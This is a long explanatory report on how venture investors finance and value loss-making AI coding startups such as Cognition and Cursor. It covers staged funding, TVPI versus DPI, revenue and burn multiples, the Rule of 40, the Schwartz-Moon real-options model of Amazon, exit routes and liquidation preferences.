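### How investors choose companies

The average venture firm in Gompers and colleagues' survey looked at 200 companies a year and invested in four. 47% of respondents named the team as the most important factor in choosing a company, far more than named the product or the business model.

When deciding what to pay, 46% of the venture capitalists surveyed gave the most weight to the likely exit and 29% to the prices of comparable companies. Only 22% calculated the present value of future cash flows, the method that finance textbooks recommend. A fifth made no cash flow forecast, which may be partly justified because the investors surveyed said that fewer than 30% of their companies met their projections.

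The investors gave these answers before AI coding tools existed. Those who bought into older companies were more exacting, and only 7% of them did without forecasts. They also accepted a lower return, 3.2 times their money on average. For an investor to earn that return on Cognition's December valuation of $78 billion, the company would need to be worth about $250 billion, even without further dilution.

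### Paying in stages

A fund rarely gives a startup all the money it might need at once. It pays for the next stage, then decides from the results whether to continue. Each stage therefore gives the fund an option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to invest more. Paul Gompers showed in 1995 that venture investors kept a closer watch on companies with few physical assets and heavy research spending, where they had less to recover if the company failed.

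Kerr and colleagues explain the value of stopping with a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected value is $100, so an investor who has to pay for everything at once should refuse. But suppose a test can identify the one project in ten that has a real chance:

1. The test has a 10% chance of a good result. If it is bad, the investor stops and never spends the $110.
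2. After a good result, the project has a 10% chance of success and an expected value of $1,000. Subtracting the $110 leaves $890.
3. Before the test, the investor has a 10% chance of reaching that point, which is worth $89. Any test that costs less than $89 is worth running.

The project's overall chance of success is still 1%, but it becomes a good investment because the investor can avoid most of the cost when it is going to fail.

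For a coding startup, the first stage might test whether developers like the tool and the second whether their employers will pay for it. Investors can judge this from revenue growth within months, while proof of lasting profit can take years. Because they must decide every few months whether to continue, they tend to judge a company by its growth, which gives founders good reason to produce it. But a company can also grow by selling below cost, as Cursor did when its gross margin was negative.

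Staging also endangers companies that are doing well. A startup may need money just when investors have stopped providing it, as Pets.com and living.com did in 2000. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call this financing risk and argue that it harms very innovative companies most. A company can protect itself by raising more money at the start, but its investors then have fewer chances to stop funding it. Cognition's December 2026 round reduced this risk.

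### Do venture-backed companies grow more?

Kerr and colleagues followed companies that first received venture money between 1986 and 1997. By 2007, 75% had closed, but the rest employed 3.6 times as many people as the whole group had at the start. Among similar companies without venture money, 66% had closed, and the rest employed only two-thirds as many people as that whole group had at the start.

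Puri and Zarutskie (2012), in *On the Life Cycle Dynamics of Venture-Capital- and Non-Venture-Capital-Financed Firms*, made a similar comparison using 25 years of data. Venture-backed companies grew larger, whether they succeeded or failed, but were no more profitable at exit than their matched companies, as one would expect if investors reward growth first. The study also found that venture-backed companies failed less often overall, mainly because fewer closed in the first years after funding. That conflicts with the higher closure rate in Kerr and colleagues' simpler comparison, so the evidence on growth is stronger than the evidence on survival.

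Newer census data also show heavy early spending. *Dynamics of High-Growth Young Firms and the Role of Venture Capitalists* (Ando, 2025) finds that venture-backed companies typically raise more than ten times their revenue in their first year. About 22% of them became high-growth companies, compared with less than 1% of all companies.

Much of this difference comes from selection, since funds look for companies that could grow quickly anyway. In Ando's economic model, venture investors' advice makes their companies 22% larger at age ten than they would be with money from wealthy individuals. If the companies borrowed from a bank instead, they would be about half as large. These model results suggest that being able to raise money by selling shares matters more than the investors' advice.

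### Paper gains and cash

A later funding round can make a fund look successful long before it receives any money. Suppose a fund pays $10 million for 10% of a startup. The next year, new investors put in $80 million at a post-money valuation of $400 million. The first fund's stake falls to 8% but is worth $32 million on paper, more than three times what it paid. If the company later sells for $150 million and the owners split the proceeds in proportion to their stakes, the fund gets $12 million.

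Funds therefore report two ratios. Total value to paid-in capital (TVPI) is the cash already paid out plus the estimated value of the remaining shares, divided by what investors have put in. Distributions to paid-in capital (DPI) is only the cash paid out, divided by the same amount. Just after the new round in the example, the investment has a TVPI of 3.2 and a DPI of zero.

Venture funds can take years to pay their investors. Carta reports that only a little more than half of the funds that started in 2020 had paid their investors anything by the end of 2025. Among 2017 funds, the median TVPI (cash paid out plus the estimated value of remaining holdings, divided by the money investors put in) was 1.89, and the top tenth reached at least 4.08, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Capital Fund Performance Analysis Reveals Industry Remains Top-Heavy with Key Performers* (2026). Those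 values can still fall, and Walker notes in *What Top 10 Percent VC Fund Performance Actually Looks Like* that the best 2017 funds had once stood above five times investors' money.

Paper values are also often out of date. US unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion) were worth a total of $4.4 trillion to $4.7 trillion in 2025, depending on the valuation method. But the average one had last raised money more than two and a half years earlier, according to PitchBook's *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report*. Managers usually start raising their next fund before the current one has sold much of its portfolio, so paper gains may be the best results they have to show. They therefore have reason to welcome a higher valuation even when it brings them no cash.

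Limited partners can't spend paper gains or commit them to new funds. Few companies listed their shares after early 2022, and by March 2025 Correlation Ventures counted this as the longest such drought on record. Carta's *VC Fund Performance* (2025) reports that with fewer exits, investors got less cash back and had less to put into new funds, so those funds had less to invest in startups.

NVCA's *2026 Yearbook* (2026), from the US venture industry's trade association, reports that in 2025 startups received $320 billion and investors got $217 billion back. New funds raised only $67 billion, the least in nine years. Sales of existing stakes came to another $106 billion. These sales give the seller cash, but the buyer then has to wait for the exit.

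In *定量视角*, a PitchBook note, Fullerton and Zheng (2026) report that nearly every group of funds since 2016 was still behind the usual pace of repayment in 2026. SpaceX has since listed its shares and Anthropic has filed to do so, which should help funds that own shares in either company. Funds without shares in any of the largest companies may receive little of the cash from such listings.

### Following the crowd into AI

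Ten companies received 30% of the money that US startups raised in 2025, or about $96 billion. In February 2026 OpenAI alone raised $110 billion, roughly a third of the 2025 total. Fullerton and Zheng say that venture investment has rarely been so concentrated in one sector. The ten largest venture funds also took 42.9% of new commitments to funds in 2025, according to PitchBook's *Q3 2025 Quantitative Perspectives* (2025). Funds of that size need very large exits.

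Critics can reasonably call this herding. Some investors told Gompers and colleagues that they looked for hot sectors because they believed their limited partners paid them to. Others said they avoided such sectors or ignored fashion. Some evidence supports avoiding them. Correlation Ventures found that investments made during the last three long US recessions did better than those made in the year before each one, when more money was available.

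One reply is that new technologies may need many investors at once. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that when money is plentiful, investors can back unusual ideas with less fear that nobody will fund the next stage. Kerr and colleagues report that startups first funded in such periods failed more often, but that the successful ones were worth more when they listed or sold.

Investors also argue that AI is a better bet than most investment trends. Correlation Ventures found that returns on new software investments rose for about five years after the internet boom began in 1993, and again after the iPhone and its app store appeared. It expects AI to follow the same pattern because people adopted it so quickly. But it warns that such shifts are easier to identify afterward, and returns on drug companies were poor after scientists finished sequencing the human genome in 2003. Even if the pattern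 holds, a five-year period that began with ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would end in late 2027. A fund that invested in a coding startup in December 2026 would be investing near the end of that period.

George and Clark (2026), in *Why $1B Exits are Dead*, suggest that AI companies may become much larger than most investors expect. George is a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and Clark is VenCap's chief investment officer, so both have an interest in that being true. If they are right, investors could justify paying higher prices for the eventual winners, but not for every company trying to become one.

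### Pressure to spend and the choice to stay profitable

The fees that venture funds charge can add to the pressure. A $5 billion fund with a 2% annual fee pays its managers $100 million a year, however its companies perform. The technology writer M.G. Siegler argues that funds with plenty of cash kept looking for deals after exits became scarce, partly to earn their fees. Founders who take a large investment usually also agree to a plan for spending it.

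Cursor's success made that pressure stronger. Walker (2025), in *Cursor Went From 1M to 1B Revenue in Two Years*, writes that growth on this scale has changed what investors consider great and outweighs their concerns about margins. He writes that large funds have lost interest in companies that are merely growing well, and he advises founders to think carefully about whether to take venture money at all.

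The interests of founders and funds can also diverge later. Kerr and colleagues note that a fund may close a company that seems unlikely to bring a high return, even when closing is not best for the company. A fund may also list a company too early because a successful exit will help its managers raise their next fund. Practical Founders' *The Brutal Power Law of Venture Investing Applies to Venture Funds Too* warns that founders whose venture-backed companies grow too slowly may get nothing from a small sale, since investors often have the right to be paid first.

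Defenders of these terms argue that founders choose them and get something valuable in return. If the company fails, founders don't have to repay the money, and they may have drawn a salary for years while testing an idea that no bank would have financed. Funds also have reasons to treat founders well, since a reputation for closing companies too readily could lose them the next good investment. This defense is weaker when a founder accepts the money without understanding how large a sale or listing the fund needs.

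Some founders would do better to stay small and profitable. The founder in the dividend example received about $44.5 million over eight years and still owned 90% of the company. If venture rounds had cut that stake to 15%, the founder would have needed a sale of almost $300 million to receive as much.

This choice is harder in AI coding, where a profitable startup has to compete with tools sold below cost. Easy switching helps a little, because customers who leave for a cheaper tool can come back if its owner runs out of money or raises prices. A small company with low costs could wait for that to happen to another startup, but it would probably have to wait much longer for Anthropic or OpenAI.

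## How investors value a company that loses money

A fund has to agree on a price for a coding startup's shares long before the startup makes a profit. To value a profitable company, investors often start from the price-to-earnings ratio, which is the company's value divided by its yearly profit. A company worth $2 billion that earns $100 million a year has a ratio of 20, which investors can compare with the ratios of similar companies.

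The ratio of a company's value to its profit is useless when the company makes a loss. The invented company was worth 2,000 after its share sale and had lost 60, so its ratio was minus 33. A loss of 120 would have raised the ratio to minus 17, even though the company had done worse. A tiny profit also distorts the ratio, since earnings of 1 would make it 2,000. McKinsey Quarterly's *Valuing dot Coms* (2000) called shorthand valuation "absurd" for companies with no earnings and extremely fast growth, and valued Amazon from a forecast of its business instead. Startup investors still use shorthand, but they compare a company's value with its revenue instead of its profit.

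### Revenue multiples

revenue multiple = valuation ÷ run-rate revenue

If an invented company is valued at 2,000 and its run-rate revenue is 125, its multiple is 16. Based on its actual revenue of 100 over the year, the multiple is 20. Anyone who knows the valuation set in a funding round and the latest run-rate can easily calculate the run-rate multiple and compare it with those of other startups.

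The multiple takes the place of a forecast. If nobody's stake shrinks in later rounds, the most an investor can pay is:

multiple today = revenue growth until exit × profit margin at exit × price-to-earnings ratio at exit ÷ required return

Suppose investors expect revenue to grow tenfold, buyers at the exit to pay 25 times earnings, and their own money to triple.

| Net profit margin at exit | Highest multiple worth paying today |
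|---|---|
| 25% | 21 |
| 10% | 8 |
| 5% | 4 |

Two startups with the same revenue and growth can therefore be worth very different amounts. Investors can partly account for this by dividing the valuation by gross profit instead of revenue. Cognition does not publish its gross margin, but at its December valuation it would be worth about 74 times its annualized gross profit if the margin were 75%, like that of ordinary software, and about 186 times if it were 30%.

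### Retention, burn and the Rule of 40

Investors use other measures to judge whether revenue will last and what it costs to obtain. Net revenue retention covers the first question:

net revenue retention = what last year's customers pay now ÷ what they paid a year ago

A company with net revenue retention of 120% would grow by a fifth in a year without finding any new customers, while one with 80% has to replace a fifth of its revenue each year to stay the same size. Gross revenue retention ignores any increase in existing customers' spending. In the earlier example of ten customers, net retention was 900% but gross retention would be 60%.

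Both measures cover only customers from a year ago, who may account for a small share of a fast-growing company's revenue. Cognition's run-rate was $37 million in May 2025. Even if its customers at that time had tripled their spending, they would have supplied less than a quarter of its $492 million run-rate a year later. Retention also doesn't measure cost, so a customer who doubles their usage of a tool sold below cost improves the company's retention while adding to its loss.

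The investor David Sacks popularized a measure of what growth costs, the burn multiple:

burn multiple = net cash burn ÷ net new annual recurring revenue

In *David Sacks breaks down the Burn Multiple*, Sacks gives the example of a startup that burns $3 million in a quarter and adds $1 million of recurring revenue, for a burn multiple of 3. He calls a multiple under 1 amazing, 1 to 1.5 great and 1.5 to 2 good. In *How Startups Should Think About Capital Efficiency in this COVID period*, Sacks (2020) wrote that investors look harder at burn and margins during downturns, so a startup can struggle to raise money at a burn rate that investors accepted a year earlier.

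The burn multiple includes all spending, so a company can't easily improve it by moving costs from one line of its accounts to another. But the timing of payments affects it. If the invented company adds 50 of recurring revenue in a year, its burn of 40 gives a multiple of 0.8. Without the 20 that customers paid in advance, its burn would be 60 and the multiple 1.2.

A company can also achieve a good burn multiple by adding unprofitable revenue. Cursor's run-rate rose from $1 billion in November 2025 to about $2 billion in February 2026. Over roughly the same period, it lost about $58 million serving its customers. Even if it had burned another $200 million on other costs, its burn multiple would have been about 0.26, far better than Sacks's top grade requires. Yet at a gross margin of minus 23%, an extra $1 billion of yearly revenue adds $230 million to the yearly loss.

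SaaStr's *A low burn multiple is great* warns that founders who rely on the burn multiple are assuming they will raise another round. A company that burns 90 in a year to add 100 of recurring revenue has a multiple of 0.9, but with 60 left in the bank, it will run out of money in eight months at that rate.

The Rule of 40 combines growth and profit:

growth rate + profit margin ≥ 40%

A company passes the Rule of 40 if its revenue growth and profit margin add up to at least 40%. A company growing by 20% with a 20% margin just passes, and so does one that doubles its revenue with a margin of minus 60%. The rule lets a company trade profit for growth, one percentage point for another. Cognition's run-rate grew by about 1,230% in the year to May 2026, so it would have passed even if it had lost $11 for every dollar of revenue.

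Amazon's results show how badly the rule can do when growth is changing fast.

| Year | Revenue growth | Operating margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 169% | −37% | 132 |
| 2000 | 68% | −31% | 37 |
| 2001 | 13% | −13% | 0 |
| 2002 | 26% | 2% | 28 |
| 2003 | 34% | 5% | 39 |

Amazon passed the test easily in 1999, shortly before lenders began to doubt the company. It got its worst score in 2001, when it was cutting its losses and earning more from each customer. It narrowly failed in its first profitable year.

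The venture investor Fred Wilson argues in AVC's *Some Thoughts On Burn Rates* that the rule suits fairly mature subscription businesses, where investors understand how revenue relates to value. He prefers to compare the rise in a company's value over a year with the cash it used, and likes the rise to be about five times the cash. He admits that the value is hard to measure when there has been no funding round.

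If the revenue multiple stays the same, Wilson's ratio is the revenue multiple divided by the burn multiple. At 56 times revenue, even a startup with a terrible burn multiple of 5 creates about $11 of value for each dollar it burns. At ten times revenue it creates $2, which Wilson considers too little. Heavy spending that looks worthwhile when valuations are high can therefore look wasteful once they fall.

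### Working backward from $78 billion

The venture capital method starts from the exit. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 10% of a startup, which values it at $1,000 million. Later rounds leave the investor with 80% of that stake, or 8% of the company. To make five times the original money, the investor needs the 8% to be worth $500 million, so the company has to sell for $6,250 million. In general:

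value today = expected exit value × share of ownership kept ÷ required return multiple

An investor can use the formula to set a price, or work backward from a price to the exit value it requires. To triple their money while keeping 80% of their original stake, investors in Cognition would need the company to be sold or listed at about $293 billion. If buyers then paid ten times revenue, Cognition would need revenue of about $29 billion, some 21 times its run-rate in December 2026.

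| Return wanted | Ownership kept | Revenue multiple at exit | Exit value | Revenue needed | Yearly growth for five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 90% | 20 | $173 billion | $9 billion | 44% |
| 3 times | 80% | 20 | $293 billion | $15 billion | 60% |
| 3 times | 80% | 10 | $293 billion | $29 billion | 84% |
| 3 times | 80% | 5 | $293 billion | $59 billion | 111% |
| 5 times | 70% | 10 | $557 billion | $56 billion | 109% |

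Growth of 84% a year looks modest compared with Cognition's recent growth, but $29 billion is most of the $34 billion that companies spent on AI coding in 2026, according to the estimate Rojas reported. Either the market has to grow much larger or Cognition has to take much of it from Anthropic and OpenAI. Stanciuc reports that Andrew Sugrue of Avenir, which has invested about $1 billion in Cognition, told Bloomberg he expects AI coding to be the largest market in AI.

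The exit multiple is the weakest assumption. SpaceX's price for Cursor was about 22 times run-rate revenue, so a multiple of 20 has a recent precedent. But even ten times revenue is a high price for a mature company, because at a 25% net margin it equals 40 times earnings. If Cognition's margin were 10% and investors paid 25 times earnings, its shares would be worth 2.5 times revenue, and it would need $117 billion of revenue to reach the same exit value.

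Investors using this method also have to allow for failure. An investor who gives Cognition a 50% chance of success, and expects to lose everything otherwise, needs a successful exit at $585 billion to average a threefold return. Some investors instead require a higher return to cover their failures, but doing both would count the same risk twice.

### Three rounds at almost the same multiple

The table tracks Cognition's valuation and revenue across its three funding rounds of 2026, a comparison that is rarely possible. The last column shows the revenue the company would need for investors in each round to triple their money, assuming they keep 80% of their original stake and the company sells for ten times revenue.

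| Round | Money raised | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Multiple | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Over $1 billion | $26 billion | $492 million | 53 | $10 billion |
| September | Over $2 billion | $48 billion | Almost $900 million | 53 | $18 billion |
| December | Over $3 billion | $78 billion | Over $1.4 billion | 56 | $29 billion |

Dina (2026), in *Cognition hit $48bn without paying a higher multiple*, points out that people who see a bubble usually look for rising multiples. In September, investors paid the same multiple, or price per dollar of revenue, for Cognition as in May, and its valuation had risen because its revenue had. The December multiple was only slightly higher. This is good evidence against the idea that investors simply became more excited about the same business.

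Cognition's steady multiple of 53 could have been too high all along. Because the company was growing so fast, a steady multiple also meant a rising forecast. In May, investors needed Cognition to reach about $10 billion of revenue, and by December, $29 billion. Growing 20-fold is normally harder from $1.4 billion than from $492 million, so a company's multiple would normally fall as it grows.

Cognition's growth seems to have held up so far. Its run-rate rose by about 24% a month in the year to May, 19% a month from May to September and 17% a month from September to December. Much of the growth in the year to May came from buying Windsurf in July 2025, which more than doubled Cognition's recurring revenue, according to its chief executive, Scott Wu (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Without that doubling, it would have been at most about 17% a month, so the underlying pace may hardly have changed.

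If growth continued at the same rate for another year, Cognition's run-rate would be about $9.2 billion, and the December price would be 8.5 times that. If growth slowed to 8% a month, run-rate would reach only $3.5 billion, and the price would be 22 times that.

A valuation is also a less independent test of a company's worth when existing investors set the price. In November, when Cognition was discussing its December round, most of the interest came from existing backers, Dina reports. Four of the five firms that led the December round had also invested in September. Existing investors know the company well and pay the higher price for any new shares they buy, but that price also raises the reported value of the shares they already hold. The September round was a more independent test because two new investors, Andreessen Horowitz and Accel, led it.

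### How run-rate revenue misleads

At a valuation of 56 times run-rate revenue, an extra $1 million of revenue in one month adds $12 million to run-rate revenue and about $670 million to the valuation. A startup that is about to raise money has a strong reason to calculate its run-rate from its best month or week.

Some AI companies calculate annualized revenue from a single week. Huxiu's *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, gives two examples, the Chinese model makers MiniMax and Zhipu. MiniMax told investors that its annualized revenue had passed $800 million, and management later said it had multiplied one week's revenue in August by 52. The figure implies monthly revenue 3.4 times the average for the first half of the year. Zhipu reported about $1.6 billion when it multiplied August's revenue by 12, and more than $2 billion, at least 25% higher, when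 it multiplied revenue from the last week of August by 52.

A seasonal peak can have the same effect. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's advertising run-rate at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales of November 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). It had been $2 billion before the holidays. When a coding tool bills by usage, one large customer's big project can lift a month's revenue in much the same way.

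Companies also differ in which revenue they count. In October 2026 OpenAI told prospective investors that its annualized revenue was close to $50 billion, while press reports two months earlier had put it at $68 billion. A source told the Financial Times that the higher figure included the gross revenue of OpenAI's partners, to make it comparable with Anthropic's. At any given valuation, OpenAI's ratio of valuation to revenue is about 36% higher with the lower figure. SiliconANGLE's *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (2026) reports that technology shares fell the day the lower figure came out, and the Nasdaq lost 1.25%. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, investors reacted so strongly because they treat annualized revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic as the clearest sign of demand.

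Some startups may include signed contracts that bring in no revenue yet in their revenue figures. In *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth*, Chang (2026) reports that founders and investors were asking whether companies clearly separate these contracts from active business.

The quality of a company's revenue is also harder for outsiders to judge when a customer owns shares in the company. Dina and SiliconANGLE both name the chipmaker Nvidia as an investor in Cognition's September round, although Cognition does not include it in its list of investors. Nvidia also uses Cognition's Devin to design chips. Dina raises this concern about Cognition's revenue but notes that there is nothing improper about the arrangement.

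If an investor spends $10 million a year more on a startup's product than it otherwise would, and the startup is valued at 53 times its revenue, the extra spending adds $530 million to the valuation. An investor with 1% of the shares gains only $5.3 million on paper, but one with more than about 1.9% gains more than the extra $10 million it spends in a year. A careful investor would therefore want to see revenue from shareholders listed separately, although there is no evidence that Nvidia buys more of Devin than it needs.

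Auditors don't check run-rate revenue, and Cognition doesn't have to reconcile the figure with its accounts. Investors in a funding round can ask for monthly sales, customer lists and contracts, so they may know much more than the public. Outsiders who calculate a multiple from a press release have to trust the company's figure.

### Why uncertainty can raise the value

All these methods reduce a wide range of possible futures to a single forecast, stated or implied. In *Rational Pricing of Internet Companies*, Schwartz and Moon (2000) tried to value the whole range using real-options theory, which applies the mathematics of financial options to business decisions such as whether to expand or close. Their test case was Amazon at the end of 1999.

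In their model, revenue *R* grows at an expected rate *μ*, and both change at random:

d*R*/*R* = *μ* d*t* + *σ* d*z*₁

d*μ* = *κ*(*m* − *μ*) d*t* + *η* d*z*₂

Here *σ* is the size of the surprises in revenue and *η* the size of the surprises in the growth rate itself. The d*z* terms are random draws. Growth drifts back toward a normal long-run rate *m* at a speed set by *κ*. The calculation then goes as follows:

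1. Amazon starts with revenue of $356 million a quarter, growing by 11% a quarter. Growth drifts toward 1.5%, closing half the gap about every ten quarters.
2. Its costs are 94% of revenue plus a fixed $75 million a quarter. It therefore breaks even at $1,250 million a quarter, three and a half times its starting revenue.
3. It has $906 million in cash and can't raise more. If the cash runs out, it goes bankrupt and is worth nothing.
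4. If it survives for 25 years, its value includes ten times its yearly operating profit at that point.
5. A computer runs this 100,000 times. After an adjustment for risk, the average result, discounted to the present, is the company's value.

Amazon's estimated value was $5.46 billion, even though the company went bankrupt in 27.9% of the simulation runs, most often in the sixth year. Small changes in the assumptions had large effects on the results.

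| Assumption | Value | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | $5.46 billion | 27.9% |
| Growth rate 10% more uncertain | $6.26 billion | 29.6% |
| Starting growth of 12.1% a quarter | $6.56 billion | 22.8% |
| Growth returns to normal 10% faster | $4.28 billion | 29.9% |
| Costs of 95% of revenue instead of 94% | $4.35 billion | 37.1% |

In the second row, Amazon is more likely to fail but is worth 15% more. One reason is limited liability, which means shareholders can lose what they paid but don't have to cover the company's debts. Suppose one business will certainly be worth 100, and another has an even chance of being worth 250 or minus 50. Both average 100, but the second one's shareholders don't have to cover the minus 50, so their shares will be worth either 250 or zero, which averages 125.

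The other reason is compounding. Revenue that grows by 10% a year for ten years reaches 2.6 times its starting level. If growth is equally likely to be zero or 20% a year for the whole ten years, the average growth rate is also 10%, but revenue reaches 3.6 times its starting level on average, because it grows to 6.2 times that level in the good case and stays flat in the bad one.

Uncertainty still could not explain Amazon's share price. After allowing for debt and employees' stock options, Schwartz and Moon valued a share at $12.42, while the market price was $76.13. To match the market price, they had to either double the uncertainty about growth, which made the modelled shares far more volatile than the real ones, or raise the profit margin before fixed costs from 6% to 30%.

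The shares later fell to $5.97, below even the model's value. But the revenue forecast was close. The model's average for five years ahead was $1.69 billion a quarter, and Amazon's actual average in 2004 was $1.73 billion. The cost assumptions were too pessimistic, since at that revenue they imply an operating profit of about $115 million a year, while Amazon made $440 million. Schwartz and Moon (2000), in *Rational Pricing of Internet Companies Revisited*, made costs uncertain too and allowed for future fundraising, which removes two of the first model's least realistic features.

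By the same reasoning, investors can rationally pay a high price for Cognition even if they think it may well fail. But this depends on Cognition making a profit on each sale, because uncertain growth is valuable only if very fast growth would bring very large profits. A tool that loses money on each sale would lose more as it grew. In the model, one extra percentage point of cost cut Amazon's value by a fifth, and outsiders' estimates of Cognition's margin could be off by tens of percentage points.

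### Do markets forgive losses from investment?

If two companies lose the same amount each year, investors should pay more for one that would break even if it stopped researching new products than for one that loses the money serving its existing customers. The first can stop losing money and keep its business.

Indirect evidence suggests that investors factor the right to close a company into its share price. Schwartz and Moon report that Philip Berger, Eli Ofek and Itzhak Swary found in 1996 that companies were worth more when their owners could get more by closing them and selling what was left. This doesn't show that investors can tell whether a loss comes from useful research or from losing money on each sale.

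Amazon's share price suggests that investors often can't tell investment from ordinary losses, or that other things matter more to them. The shares fell by 95% between late 1999 and autumn 2001, while the loss from its main business was shrinking. Chinese model makers had a similar experience in 2026. Zhipu's revenue rose steeply in the first half of the year, but its cash shortfall almost tripled to 3.96 billion yuan as it paid for computing ahead of demand. Zhipu could fairly call much of that spending investment. It still had to sell new shares in September for less than half the July price, Huxiu reports.

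### Growth against margins

Cursor's valuation in November 2025 supports Walker's view that such fast growth outweighs concerns about margins. Investors valued the company at nearly $30 billion, or about 30 times revenue, in a quarter when it spent $1.23 serving customers for every dollar of revenue.

While a company's growth is fast and uncertain, an investor can reasonably spend more time on it than on the eventual profit margin. If Cognition grows by 17% a month rather than 8%, its revenue after a year will be 2.6 times as high. An eventual margin of 30% rather than 20% would make its profit only 1.5 times as high on the same revenue. But this reasoning holds only if the margin is certain to be healthy in the end. If it might stay near zero, the margin matters most.

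The investment bank Jefferies cut the multiple it applies to model makers' sales to software developers from 50 times annualized revenue to 30, according to an article in Huxiu. The article argues that a high multiple is justified when customers renew, find it hard to switch and cost almost nothing extra to serve. Developers who buy model access can leave at any time, and gross margins are only 20% to 30% because each request costs money to serve. Most of this reasoning also applies to coding tools.

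Private investors seemed less worried. In the same month, the Chinese model maker DeepSeek was reportedly seeking a valuation of about 74 times its annualized revenue. According to Huxiu, new revenue figures still support a higher price in private rounds but may not in the stock market. Zhipu sold new shares for HK$1,588 in July and HK$714 in September, even though its revenue was growing. At the lower price, it had to issue more than twice as many shares to raise the same amount.

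## When the strategy depends on a sale or listing

Zhipu sold shares at the lower price because it needed money for computing. A company that can pay its own bills can wait for a higher price, although its existing investors can't wait indefinitely because their funds have a limited life.

Investors always need an exit, but the company needs one only if it can't earn enough from customers to cover its costs. An exit can make early investors rich even if the company keeps losing money for its new owners.

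### Can the company pay its own way?

Four questions help to judge how far a startup depends on other people's money:

1. Is its gross margin positive?
2. Would it break even if it stopped paying for growth?
3. If not, will its cash last until it would?
4. Would customers stay at a price that covers its costs?

The invented company has a gross margin of 30%, so the answer to the first question is yes. Suppose it spends half of its 90 in other costs on winning customers and developing new products, and needs the other 45 to keep the customers it has. If it stopped paying for growth, it would earn a gross profit of 30, spend 45 and still lose 15. The revenue it needs is:

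break-even revenue = cost of keeping existing customers ÷ gross margin

The revenue target is 45 ÷ 0.3, or 150. If revenue grows by 25% a year, the company reaches it in just under two years. With its other costs fixed at 90 a year, it loses about 96 over those two years but has only 80 in the bank. If customers pay another 20 in advance each year, its cash lasts, with about 24 left after two years. Otherwise it runs out of cash in the second year.

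All this assumes that competitors don't change their prices. If a rival forces the company to cut its price by 10%, its margin falls to 22% and its break-even revenue rises to about 200. If the company can raise its price by 10%, its gross profit per customer rises by a third, so its total gross profit grows as long as it loses fewer than a quarter of its customers.

Some companies can choose to be profitable. Anthropic's operations already bring in cash, although its computing commitments limit how much it could cut. Others have a positive gross margin but will run out of money before they break even, so they need more funding rounds. Amazon was in this position in early 2000. Such a company is safe only while investors keep funding it. Pets.com shut down when it could not raise more money.

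A startup needs a buyer if customers won't pay what its service costs to run and it can't lower that cost on its own. More funding only postpones the problem, but a larger company may be able to solve it. Suppose a startup pays $123 for inference for every $100 of revenue. A buyer with its own models and spare computing capacity might do the same work for half as much, which would raise the margin from minus 23% to 38.5%.

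Cursor's gross margin was minus 23% in the quarter to January 2026. Without cheaper models, it would have had to charge 54% more for the same usage to reach a margin of 20%. But it wasn't about to run out of cash, because it had raised $2.3 billion in November. Nolan (2025) reports in *Cursor has growing revenue and a $29 billion valuation* that Truell was concentrating on new features at the time and had no plans for a listing. Cognition also has plenty of cash, but it doesn't publish its gross margin, so outsiders can't answer even the first question.

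### Exit routes

| Route | What investors get | Who pays for later losses |
|---|---|---|
| Sale for cash | Cash when the deal closes | The buyer |
| Sale for stock | Shares in the buyer | The buyer |
| Public listing | Shares they can sell on a stock exchange, usually after a wait | The company, with money from stock market investors |
| Licensing-and-hiring deal | A share of the license fee, if the startup pays it out | Whoever keeps the rest of the startup |
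| Sale of existing shares | Cash from a new private investor | The company, as before |

A buyer may pay for something other than the startup's expected profit. *Venture Predation*, by the law professors Wansley and Weinstein (2023), gives the example of Instagram, which had no revenue when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. Facebook was worried about how fast Instagram was gaining users.

Paying in stock lets a highly valued company make a large purchase without spending cash. Nusca (2026), in *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*, reports that SpaceX was worth $2.64 trillion when it confirmed the deal in June, so the price was about 2.3% of the company's value. The sellers risk a fall in the buyer's shares before they can sell them. If they receive $60 billion of stock at $200 a share and the share price drops to $135, their stock is worth $40.5 billion.

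A listing keeps the company independent and can raise new money, though early investors usually have to wait 180 days before selling. The company must also publish its accounts, which can stop the listing from going ahead. The office-rental company WeWork filed to list in 2019, and its listing collapsed soon after investors read the filing. A private buyer also sees the accounts, but if it decides not to buy, the public may never learn why.

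In a licensing-and-hiring deal, a larger company pays for the right to use a startup's technology and hires its leaders and some of its engineers. Google made such a deal with Windsurf in 2025. The larger company gets the people it wants without buying the business, and may face less scrutiny from competition authorities. The startup remains a separate company but loses the people most likely to make it profitable. How much its investors and remaining staff receive depends on the terms.

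Investors and founders can also cash out while the company keeps going by selling some of their shares privately. Menlo Ventures sold half of its Uber shares this way and made 93 times its money on them, according to Wansley and Weinstein. They also quote a lawyer who said in 2021 that founders sold some shares in half of early funding rounds.

### Who gets paid first

When a startup is sold, what each owner gets depends on more than the price, because investors often have a liquidation preference, which is the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. For example, investors who paid $1 billion for 25% of a startup, valuing it at $4 billion, would get their $1 billion back first.

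Suppose the investors can either take $1 billion from a sale or convert to ordinary shares and receive a quarter of the price. If the startup sells for $2 billion, a quarter is $500 million, so they take the $1 billion, and the founders and staff share the rest. Converting gives the investors more only if the startup sells for more than $4 billion.

| Sale price | Investors | Founders and staff |
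|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $4 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| $8 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion |

If the company sells for between $1 billion and $4 billion, every dollar above $1 billion goes to the founders and staff. The investors gain nothing by holding out for $3 billion instead of $1.5 billion, so they may prefer a quick sale. At $1 billion or less, the founders get nothing for their shares, so they have little reason to agree unless the buyer pays them separately to stay.

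Some investors negotiate a stronger version, called participating preferred stock, which gives them their money back and then a share of the rest. In the $2 billion sale they would get $1.25 billion.

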